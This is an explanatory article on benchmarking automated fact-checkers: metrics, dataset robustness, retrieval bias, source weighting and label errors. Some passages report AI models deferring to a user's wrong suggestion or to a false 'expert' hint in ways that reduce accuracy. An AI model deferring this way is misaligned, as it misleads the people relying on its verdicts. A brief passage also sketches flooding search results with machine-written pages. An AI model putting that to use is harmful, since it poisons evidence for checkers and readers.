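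METEOR also compares wording rather than meaning. The organisers had members of 13 teams rate samples of one another's evidence, which produced 278 usable ratings. Among other things, raters judged how much of the annotators' evidence the checker had found, which is what the matching step should measure. These ratings had almost no correlation with the automatic score (0.005). One checker's evidence contradicted the annotators' evidence and gave different numbers, but scored highly because the wording was similar. Another piece of evidence got top marks from the human rater but scored badly because its answer differed in length and wording.

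The teams still ranked in much the same order in the human ratings, so the score seems more useful for comparing whole systems than for judging whether the evidence for a single claim was good enough.

The 2025 competition used a newer measure called Ev2R. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into separate facts and checks how many of them appear in the checker's evidence, so differences in wording should matter much less. But a checker that settles a claim with different evidence may find few of the annotators' facts and lose the point, and the language model can make mistakes.

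### From 11% to 63%, then new rules

In 2024, the organisers' baseline scored 11% on about 2,200 hidden test claims. Of the 21 teams that entered, 18 beat it. The winner, INFACT, used GPT-4o and scored 63%, and HerO scored 57%. Small models were about as good as large ones at writing questions, but the top teams used very large models for the verdict.

An error with dates let some later pages, including fact-checks, into the evidence store for just over half of the test claims. This probably had little effect on the result, since INFACT scored 61% on the unaffected claims and 64% on the others, and the ranking hardly changed.

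The second competition had much tighter rules. According to the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025), it was for "open-weights, reproducible and efficient" systems. Teams could use only models that anyone can download, had to fit them on a processor with 23 GB of memory, and had about a minute per claim. Because the measure also changed, the official scores for 2025 can't be compared with those for 2024. On the old measure, the 2025 winner, AIC CTU, scored 53.6% in a later test on the development claims. That is 9 points below INFACT, but AIC CTU used a far smaller model and was tested on different claims.

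The most recent competition moved to claims that combine text with images. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a winning score of 54.6%, again counting a verdict only if the evidence passes a threshold. The third-placed system was fairly simple, using one call to a language model per claim and one reverse image search per picture (Drchal, 2026, *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*).

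### The same checkers on four datasets

Most developers test a checker on one dataset. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova and colleagues ran nine models on four:

- AVeriTeC has political and social claims, with web pages as evidence.
- SciFact has scientific claims written by experts, with 5,183 research abstracts.
- ClimateCheck has climate claims in the style of social media, with 394,269 abstracts.
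- Climate-FEVER has climate claims, with sentences from Wikipedia.

The models included two simple classifiers, which weight the claim's words by tf-idf or BM25, and two small neural networks, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer. All four use only the claim. Llama 3.1, in two sizes, judged each claim with and without evidence. AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, both from the 2025 competition, retrieved their own evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

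| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | 27.9 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Word classifier, tf-idf | no | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Word classifier, BM25 | no | 54.8 | 45.7 | 57.5 | 44.5 |
| DistilRoBERTa | no | 56.2 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 43.0 |
| Longformer | no | 57.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama 8B | no | 31.0 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
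| Llama 8B | yes | 52.6 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 70B | no | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 70B | yes | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| AIC CTU | yes | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |
| SANCTUARY | yes | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |

SANCTUARY was right on 70% of the scientific claims but did barely better than guessing on ClimateCheck, and no system exceeded 46% on Climate-FEVER. A developer who had tested SANCTUARY only on AVeriTeC and SciFact would not have known that it does poorly on climate claims.

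The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY gave more correct verdicts than AIC CTU (70.9% to 60.6%), but AIC CTU led on the 2024 official score (53.6% to 22.0%). That score counts a correct verdict only if its evidence reaches 0.25 in the matching step. SANCTUARY's evidence averaged 0.22, so most of its correct verdicts did not count.

ClimateCheck is hard partly because its claims and evidence are written in different styles. One claim reads, in paraphrase, "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", whereas the evidence is a formal abstract. On average, claims share about half as much vocabulary with their gold evidence as claims in AVeriTeC do. AIC CTU's top five results contained only 10% of the gold abstracts, and SANCTUARY's contained 12%.

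### What the claim alone gives away

The tf-idf classifier beat both competition systems on ClimateCheck by more than 20 points without being given any evidence. It learned from labelled examples only which words tend to go with which verdict. For instance, if many of a dataset's false claims contain the word "hoax", a classifier can label them correctly from that word alone.

When a claim-only model does well on a dataset, part of any checker's accuracy there may come from the same patterns in the claims. The best of these models beat random guessing by 27 to 28 points of macro-F1 on ClimateCheck but by only about 11 on SciFact, so a good score on SciFact is harder to get without reading the evidence.

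The comparison favours the classifier, because it had trained on other ClimateCheck examples and the competition systems had not. It may also have seen some of the test claims during training. Usmanova and colleagues count 7,675 claims in Climate-FEVER, but Wang and colleagues describe 1,535 claims with five Wikipedia sentences each, which makes 7,675 pairs. If the pairs were split at random, the same claim could appear in both training and test data. The same problem on ClimateCheck would explain some of the classifier's success there.

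A large language model can also do well without evidence because it has memorized the answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 may have done with old AVeriTeC claims. Either way, a developer who reports only the accuracy with evidence can't tell how much the search contributed.

### How much would better evidence help?

Giving Llama 70B passages found by BM25 raised its accuracy by 6.8 points on AVeriTeC and lowered it by 19.4 points on ClimateCheck. The model and instructions were the same, so the passages caused these changes. The smaller Llama gained 21.6 points on AVeriTeC and lost 24.4 on ClimateCheck. On SciFact, evidence made almost no difference to either model's accuracy. The 70B model gained 20.1 points on Climate-FEVER, mainly because it had done so badly without evidence, answering "refutes" for over 85% of claims when that was the right label for fewer than 20%.

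Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised the two Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Evidence clearly matters, but these gains probably overstate what better search could achieve. In AVeriTeC, annotators selected and condensed the gold evidence to justify the verdict. In SciFact, undecided claims have no gold passages, so the lack of evidence could itself reveal the verdict.

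The retrieval in these tests was also basic. It matched words in a fixed collection, and a modern search engine would probably do better.

With Claude Opus 4.8, good evidence helped much less than bad evidence hurt:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages chosen by tf-idf | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Compared with giving the model no evidence, gold evidence increased the number of correct verdicts by four on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, while tf-idf passages reduced it by 27 and 5. Even with gold evidence, the model disagreed with the label on 16 of the 55 climate claims, and better retrieval can't fix those.

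Some of the labels may be wrong. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors from across the datasets, and both attributed 38% of them to a mistaken or debatable label. The researchers therefore treat differences of less than about 5 points as unreliable.

### High accuracy without the rare verdicts

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system handles the two rarest verdicts. In the 2024 competition, INFACT scored 73% on refuted claims and 64% on supported ones, but 19% on claims with conflicting evidence and 12% on undecided ones. Those last two groups made up about 14% of the test and contributed only about 2 of INFACT's 63 points, so it would still have won without those points. Malon's system was set never to give either verdict, because its language model had predicted them too often, and it still came fifth.

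Newer checkers have the same weakness. The table shows accuracy on the AVeriTeC development claims and the F1 score for each verdict.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, tf-idf | 55.2% | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| AIC CTU | 60.6% | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Llama 70B with evidence | 70.8% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
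| SANCTUARY | 70.9% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| OpenFC | 75.4% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 77.0% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by 22 points, but the score for undecided claims hardly changes. The word classifier scores higher on these claims than every checker except GPT-5.4, although it is given no evidence and so can't detect whether evidence is missing. The test has only about 35 undecided claims, so small differences between these scores mean little, but all of them are far below the scores for the common verdicts.

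### Why did ClaimCheck score both 76.4% and 47.4%?

ClaimCheck plans searches, summarises the pages it finds, decides whether to search again and then gives a verdict. Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) report an accuracy of 76.4% in *ClaimCheck*. When Wang and colleagues tested ClaimCheck for comparison with OpenFC, it scored 47.4%.

| | Developers' test | OpenFC comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 AVeriTeC development claims | The same 500 |
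| Language model | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.1 |
| Evidence | Live Google search, pages older than the claim | Live web search, filters for ClaimCheck not stated |
| Accuracy | 76.4% | 47.4% |

ClaimCheck checked the same 500 claims with GPT-5.1 and with Qwen3-4B, a much weaker model with only 4 billion parameters. The published precision and recall figures imply that most of the errors with GPT-5.1 came from answering "not enough information". ClaimCheck gave that verdict for about 214 claims and was correct for about 20 of them. Its "supported" and "refuted" verdicts were correct 79% of the time.

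Under ClaimCheck's original instructions, "not enough evidence" is a last resort, and a claim with no credible source behind it counts as refuted. AVeriTeC's annotators had the opposite instruction, but ClaimCheck's rule suits a dataset in which 61% of the claims are refuted and 7% undecided. If every undecided verdict in the OpenFC comparison had been "refuted" instead, accuracy would have been between 65% and 71% on the same evidence, which would have closed most of the gap.

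It isn't clear whether Wang and colleagues kept the original instructions. If they did, GPT-5.1 applied them far less readily than Qwen3-4B. Putta and colleagues, the developers, had already found that accuracy depends on the model. On a sample of 100 claims, it was 76.0% with a larger Qwen3 model and 67.0% with OpenAI's o4-mini. They suspect they had fitted the instructions too closely to Qwen3.

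The accuracy of an earlier version of ClaimCheck depended even more on which model gave the verdict. In May 2025, Putta and colleagues reported 62.6% accuracy using a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on AVeriTeC to give the verdict. When GPT-4o gave the verdict instead, accuracy fell to 39.6%, below the 53.2% that GPT-4o scored with no evidence. Training had probably taught the small model how often each verdict occurs in the dataset, as well as how to weigh evidence.

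Differences in search conditions may explain the rest of the gap. Wang and colleagues don't say whether OpenFC's date and site filters also applied to ClaimCheck. ClaimCheck's developers filtered pages by date but mention no list of blocked sites, so their search could have returned an earlier fact-check of the same claim. Each figure therefore describes ClaimCheck's accuracy only with a particular combination of instructions, language model and search.

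### Scoring each stage separately

A single accuracy figure also can't show which stage failed. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the stages separately in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. In their benchmark, FactArena, 16 language models split 400 complex claims into parts, summarised evidence, and gave a verdict with reasons. At each stage, a panel of four language models compared two models' work and voted for the better one.

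FactArena turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings *Rₐ* and *R_b*, the first should win with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_b* − *Rₐ*)/400)).

| Model | Overall rating | Rank | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1320 | 1 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1128 | 2 | 55.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 1108 | 3 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1084 | 4 | 66.5% |
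| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 12 | 60.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct verdicts but ranked only fourth. By the formula, the panel would choose o3's work over Gemini's about 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy gives an incomplete picture of a model's ability, but it could equally be a sign that the panel rewards good writing, since a wrong verdict can come with a clear, well-organised explanation. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second although its accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than Gemini's. In a sample of 100 comparisons, the panel's choices matched those of human judges 75% of the time.

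FactArena's evidence stage doesn't test searching either. It sends Google the whole claim and gives the model the title and snippet of the top result, so it tests how well the model reads a snippet but not how well it would look for a better page.

FactArena's most useful finding may be that models' accuracy depends on how a claim is worded. All 16 models gave the right verdict on 85 of the claims, but when a language model rewrote those claims to mean the opposite, average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Some drop was inevitable, because Lin and colleagues had picked claims on which every model succeeded, and a few rewrites may have been faulty. But a model that had established the facts should have been able to judge the reversed claim too. The 16 models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the OpenFC and four-dataset tests also include no models released in autumn 2026.

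## Where does bias enter?

*Bias* here means error that tends in one direction, which an accuracy figure doesn't show. In the comparison between FIRE and older checkers, FIRE was more likely to accept a false claim than to reject a true one, while FacTool was the reverse. Testing on more claims averages out random errors but doesn't reduce bias. Bias can enter at any stage, and bias at one stage can hide or add to bias at another.

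### Queries that presume an answer

A search for "caffeine health risks" mostly returns pages about risks. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined how this affects people's beliefs, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first study, people gave their opinions on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote Google queries. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34% of the queries leaned toward one side, and the direction correlated weakly with the writer's opinion (0.13 to 0.24). In a second study, about food and drink, only 8% of people said they had deliberately worded their query to confirm what they believed.

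Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned 1,658 people to opposite searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. To test whether the wording alone had this effect, they showed 251 other people identical results under differently slanted caffeine queries. Their opinions didn't differ by query, so the search results must have caused the difference in the first experiment.

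These studies measured opinions rather than mistakes, and several of the topics have no correct answer. As with the searches for false headlines, only the slant in the results carries over to checkers. Whether slanted results mislead a model has to be tested on models.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* describes such a test. Each question came with its own fictional world of 19 to 29 very short documents, so the models couldn't answer from memory. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer before the model began searching. In another, the first page of results always held the same three documents, but either the one supporting the right answer or the one supporting the wrong answer came first. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

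| Model | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Fall in how often searches found counter-evidence | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document came first | The same, with all evidence supplied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 33.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 |
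| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |

The wrong suggestion changed how the GPT models searched, and they often never found the evidence against it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found that evidence about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. The suggestion had no effect on the three larger Claude models, but the order of the results did affect them. The order had little effect on GLM-5, partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of those trials.

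Every claim sent to a checker is a suggestion that may be wrong, although asking for a check probably invites more doubt than stating one's own theory. Wording can also affect the answer after the search is over. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models given documents on health questions answered correctly most often when the question presumed the right answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presumed the wrong one.

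Developers can test whether a question's wording biases the verdict by asking about the same claim in several ways. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) uses five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that cites evidence for the claim. A checker without this bias would reach the same verdict at every level.

### Which collections, countries and languages?

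Even when a query is neutral, the collection it is run on can be biased. In *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022) took a checker trained on FEVER and changed only the collection it searched. The table shows its accuracy in percent on six sets of claims.

| Collection | FEVER | SciFact | Climate | US presidential debates | Search-engine questions | Fool Me Twice |
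|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summaries | 74 | 39 | 43 | 1 | 38 | 24 |
| Scientific abstracts | 47 | 60 | 45 | 1 | 31 | 9 |
| New York Times articles | 55 | 39 | 43 | 10 | 36 | 16 |
| Google snippets | 72 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 61 | 40 |
| All four | 75 | 59 | 47 | 21 | 54 | 41 |

Most of the errors were wrong verdicts of "not enough info". For example, the checker couldn't confirm from Wikipedia that water vapour is the main greenhouse gas, but it could from scientific abstracts. The debate scores are so low partly because "not enough info" was never the correct verdict for those claims. A gap in a collection therefore leaves whole subjects undecided, rather than making this checker call true claims false. A report that counts only supported claims will make those subjects look less accurate than they are.

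Searching all four collections at once didn't fully solve the problem. SciFact includes the false claim that a stem-cell treatment causes more infections than an antibody treatment. Using only scientific abstracts, the checker found the study that refutes it. When the checker searched all four collections, web pages about similar drugs ranked above that study, and the verdict was "not enough info".

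Bias can also enter through assumptions about which country a claim concerns. In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a checker in which one language model writes queries and gives the verdict while another searches the web and summarises the results. They tested it on claims from PolitiFact, mostly about the United States. For claims that didn't mention a place, searching sharply lowered some models' scores. Tian and colleagues suspect that models without search treat these claims as American, which is usually right for this dataset, whereas a search can find good evidence about the wrong place. If so, the same assumption would cause errors on claims from other countries.

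The best figures on differences between languages come from Zhuang, who tested several checkers on 100 claims in each of ten languages, half of them true and half false. Average accuracy across eight versions of the checkers was 75% for Norwegian, 72% for Indonesian and 66% for Russian, but only 54% for Serbian and Romanian and 52% for Italian, hardly better than guessing.

Zhuang links these differences to how closely each language resembles English. The link is weak, because Indonesian came second and Italian last. With 100 claims per language, chance could move a score by about ten points. Each language also has its own claims, which may be harder or easier than the others. The results still show that a checker's accuracy in one language doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in another.

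Searching in more than one language raised PASS-FC's accuracy slightly, from 60.5% to 61.9% over all ten languages with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy rose most in Russian, from 62% to 69%, mainly because English pages supplied the missing evidence.

PASS-FC's search procedure also leans towards "supported". It searches again only after a verdict of "contradicted" or "inconclusive", so it never rechecks a claim it has wrongly supported. In one of Zhuang's examples, the claim, from October 2020, was that more than 225,000 people had died of Covid-19. PASS-FC first found a figure of 219,660 and returned "contradicted". It then searched again, found a Spanish-language CNN report of at least 226,711 deaths, and changed the verdict to "supported", which was correct. However, the model also justified the new verdict by wrongly stating that 222,625, another figure it had found, is above 225,000.

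### How models weigh conflicting sources

Readers often judge a page by who published it and whether it cites evidence. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, investigated whether language models do the same. They collected real web pages giving opposite answers to questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer". A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of these contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer:

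win rate(*p*) = contests in which the model sided with *p* / all contests involving *p*.

Each pair appeared in both orders, so that position wouldn't favour either side.

Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either barely changed the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence to say that the text was about the question raised it substantially. The models seemed to favor relevance much as rerankers favor shared words. The models' ratings of how convincing each paragraph was on its own did little to explain which paragraphs won.

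The experiment removed web addresses and dates, so the models could not prefer a medical journal to a blog because of its reputation. It tests how models respond to signs of credibility in the text. The models are also old, and even among them GPT-4 was an exception, in that the similarity between paragraph and question did not strongly predict its choices.

The pattern is less clear in real search results. Hagström and colleagues measured how much passages in DRUID changed the verdicts of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Word overlap with the claim and references to other sources hardly predicted a passage's influence. Both models were more likely to follow a refutation if it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such pages address the claim directly and give several arguments. These are correlations, whereas Wan and colleagues changed the text and observed the result.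 Adding a sentence may well change the verdict when the evidence is closely balanced, even if such differences explain little of the variation in influence among ordinary web pages.

In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy rose with the stated credibility of its source, but its confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to words, did not. A checker that uses these probabilities to decide when to withhold a verdict could therefore treat a rumour and an official report alike.

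### Ten copies of one report

When ten sites publish the same agency story, they have one source between them. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The odds that a claim is true, after several independent reports, are

odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *Lₙ*,

where each *L* is how many times more likely that report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each independent report has an *L* of 3. One report raises the chance to 43%, two raise it to 69%, and ten make the claim almost certain.

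Now suppose nine of the ten sites reprint whatever the agency sends. They would have run the story whether or not it was true, so each of their reports has an *L* of 1 and the chance stays at 43%. Two reporters who investigated separately provide more evidence than all ten pages. A site that checked the story before repeating it provides some evidence, but less than a separate investigation.

Checkers that average scores across passages mistakenly count copies as new evidence. In the entailment-model example, averaging passages A and B made the claim supported, by 0.45 to 0.38. Adding a second copy of B changes the averages to 0.33 for support and 0.48 for contradiction, so the claim is contradicted. A rule that marks a claim as contradicted whenever any passage contradicts it isn't affected by copies, but one bad page can trigger it.

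Copies can also fill the first page of results, much as publishers can fill a data void by repeating a phrase that nobody else uses. Language models have made this easier, because they can reword a story so that the copies no longer look alike. Wan and colleagues warned in 2024 of a possible flood of machine-written pages but did not test its effect. Their other results suggest it could work if a program produced a page for every likely wording of a question, since each page would then seem highly relevant to the model reading it.

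### Leaning in the verdict

One source of bias is the model's prior beliefs. When given no evidence, Llama 3.1 8B rejected the claim in 58% of the cases where DRUID's passage supported it, but the passages usually moved the model in the right direction. On two artificial datasets, Hagström and colleagues found that models followed supporting passages much more readily than refuting ones, and sometimes became more confident in a claim after reading a refutation. This rarely happened with the real passages in DRUID, so the artificial tests probably exaggerate the problem.

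A hint from an earlier stage can have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines AI judges that inspect another program's work, which is a different task from checking claims. In one case, two judges confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows correctly. One had received a false warning from an "expert", and it scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave 0.99. If a claim checker passes one model's first guess to the next, the second model may defer to it in the same way.

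Models can also lean towards the most common verdict. Of the 588 statements that Tian and colleagues used, 84% were false, counting "barely true" as false. A program that always answered "false" would be right 84% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 46%. On a sample of 100, an early version of GPT-4 scored 48% without search and 68% with it. A model that hardly ever answers "true" would score about 48%, but so could one that guessed badly in both directions. Publishing the number of errors of each kind would show which explanation is right.

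Political bias is harder to measure, and figures about it are easy to misread. Tian and colleagues looked up their checker's sources in Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news sites, and placed them on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right). The sources averaged −0.54. GPT-4 judged which side each statement would favour if it were true, and these ratings averaged 0.53. PolitiFact, rated −1, appeared almost as often as the other nine most-used sites combined, so its rating had a large effect on the sources' average.

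Neither number shows that the verdicts lean left or right. A left-of-centre source can be correct about a claim that favours the right, and the sample contains only statements that PolitiFact chose to check. A checker that rejected more right-leaning claims than left-leaning ones might still be accurate, if more of the right-leaning claims in the sample were false. A test for bias should compare how often the checker rejects true claims that favour each side, and how often it accepts false ones. Tian and colleagues compared the sources' lean in cases where searching corrected a verdict with cases where it made a correct verdict wrong, and found no clear pattern.

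### Do the remedies work?

When a query is slanted, also searching for the opposite claim may add little. To build their dataset, Wan and colleagues searched for statements such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful" and took 20 results for each, but many of the pages were the same. The queries in the caffeine studies differed more, since "benefits" and "risks" are separate topics with pages of their own. A checker will probably get more from searching for a different kind of evidence than from negating the original query.

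Leung and Urminsky tested several remedies on people. A second search didn't weaken the link between people's opinions before and after searching. Asking people beforehand to imagine the opposite search narrowed the gap between the groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. Changing the results worked better. In one study, a custom search engine alternated results for the person's own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". This shifted opinions, and people found the mixed results just as useful. The study did not test whether the new opinions were more accurate, and Leung acknowledges in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* that broader results could expose people to more inaccurate content. If a claim is plainly false, a search for supporting evidence may find only bad pages.

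Telling a model to look for counter-evidence isn't reliable either. *Cognitive Bias Signatures* reports that such instructions sometimes made agents open more counter-evidence but answer less accurately. The order effect almost disappeared when the models received every document in full at the start (last column of the paper's table), which suggests a more promising approach. After an agent finishes searching, a checker could give all the evidence to a model that hasn't followed the search. That test used only five short documents, so the effect might return with longer evidence.

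*Source ratings* mark which sites a checker should trust. PASS-FC uses a language model to list credible sites for each claim. Without that step, its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.2% on scientific claims, or by seven claims out of 191, but only from 70.2% to 69.8% on AVeriTeC. Ratings made by people have gaps. Media Bias/Fact Check had no usable rating for 26% of the evidence in DRUID, and it covered only 55% of the sources other than PolitiFact that Tian and colleagues' checker used. A checker that discards unrated sites will probably lose small, local and foreign-language publishers first.

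Critics object that source ratings reflect the judgements of the people who make them. Someone has to decide what counts as reliable, or where the political centre is, and the centre in the United States is different from the centre in India or France. Combining several raters, as the quality score used by Tian and colleagues does, reduces the effect of individual opinions but not of assumptions that all the raters share.

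A checker without source ratings isn't neutral, because the search engine and the language model already favour some sites, for reasons that outsiders can't inspect. Anyone can read a published list of ratings and dispute an entry, and a developer can run the checker with two different lists and report which verdicts change. These are good reasons to show ratings to the model and the reader, but weaker reasons to block every site with a low score, because an unreliable site may still host the original document or video. Reliability and political lean need separate ratings. A checker that excluded every site left or right of centre would lose PolitiFact, the most direct source for many of the claims that Tian and colleagues tested.

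Removing duplicates is easy when the text is identical. For rewritten copies, the checker has to look for a shared origin, such as the same agency, study or quoted official, and count each origin once. It should keep the original report if it can find one, because copies often omit details. Comparing only the wording can also penalize independent reports that confirm each other, as maximal marginal relevance does.

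Another suggestion is to hide the speaker's name, so that a model can't judge a claim by who made it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) shows that the speaker does affect models' judgements. People rated New Age statements as more credible when they came from a scientist (4.34 out of 7) than from a spiritual leader (3.69), but the models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format. When the statements were rewritten in the vocabulary of physics but remained equally empty, the models favoured the scientist, so they seemed to prefer the speaker whose role matched the wording.

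But a checker often needs to know who is speaking, as with the Nigerian candidate's claim about unemployment. The checker could use the name to interpret the claim and search for evidence, then give the verdict model a version that names the country but not the speaker. If the claim is about the speaker's own record, the name has to stay. The developer can then change it to the name of a politician from another party in both the claim and the evidence, leave everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

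## How far can a verdict be trusted, and the scores built on it?

A verdict can be reliable in four senses: a second run returns the same verdict, people who read the same evidence agree with it, the checker is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and the verdict matches the facts. A checker can do well in one sense and badly in another, so each needs its own test.

### Does a second run give the same verdict?

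Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave language models 84 false claims, each misrepresenting a real scientific paper. The models received either the whole paper or selected passages, and judged every claim three times. Nobody searched the web, so the evidence never changed between runs. These are the results with detailed instructions:

| Model | Evidence | Same verdict in all three runs | False claims judged incorrect |
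|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Whole paper | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | Selected passages | 95.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole paper | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Selected passages | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole paper | 100.0% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Selected passages | 97.6% | 48.0% |

With whole papers, GPT-5's three runs differed on 27.4% of the claims. If three runs don't all match, at least two of the three possible pairs differ, so any two runs would disagree on about 18% of the claims or more. Claude Opus 4.7 never changed its verdict when it had the whole paper, yet it missed more than half of the false claims. Taking the majority of three runs can correct an occasional slip, but it does nothing about a mistake that the model makes every time. (The test contained only false claims, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100% in both columns.)

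Live search adds more variation, as the changing Bing results in the newspaper query study showed. But Pavlíček and colleagues found that the same model could return different verdicts even for identical requests. They suspect the server's prompt cache, which reuses calculations from earlier requests, but didn't isolate the cause. When a single loaded copy of the model handled all the requests, the verdicts varied less, and one of the multi-step search procedures gained one to four points, about the size of improvement that developers often report from a single run.

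Scores for whole language models also vary between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures how well models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. It put the same questions to each model in three rounds. GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in every round, but GPT-5.4's second score (81.3) was higher than GPT-5-mini's first (78.3), so comparing those two runs would have reversed the order. The models wrote new answers each time, so the variation comes from both the answers and the scoring. Rescoring a saved set of answers would show how much comes from the scoring alone.

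### Agreement between people

Song and colleagues had three people use search results to judge the same 50 claims. All three agreed on 82% of the claims and two of the three on another 14%, so two judges agreed about 87% of the time on average. Agreement also depends on the claims. In the DRUID dataset, Hagström and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.71 overall, but ranged from 0.50 for claims checked by FactCheckNI in Northern Ireland to 0.80 for those checked by the Indian organisation Factly.

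These figures limit what a test can measure. If one person wrote the labels and a second careful person would match only 87% of them, a checker that also matches 87% may be as good as a person. A higher score could mean that the checker judges better, or only that it reproduces the first person's habits. The limit is less strict when several annotators settle their disagreements by discussion, because a good checker can match the settled labels more often than any one annotator did at first.

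Song's annotators also read the same search results as the checker, so misleading results could lead both to the same wrong verdict.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the errors counted against a checker are errors in the test. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and a label records whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every item. If a model contradicted the label, three automated judges examined its reasoning, and if all three found the reasoning sound, two people reviewed the item.

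This left 344 items for people to inspect. Of these, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on only 68. Across the whole collection, at least 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the items were ambiguous. A perfect checker would be marked wrong on that 6.7%, and its results on the ambiguous items would depend on whether it read them as the original annotators had.

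One ambiguous item required the reader to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on whether 1,000 is close enough to 1,000.3. The two people who inspected each item agreed only 52.4% of the time in the first round, far less often than Song's annotators, but they were given these items because the items were hard.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of models. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck had led o1 by 0.7 points of macro-F1 before the changes and trailed it by 4.2 afterwards.

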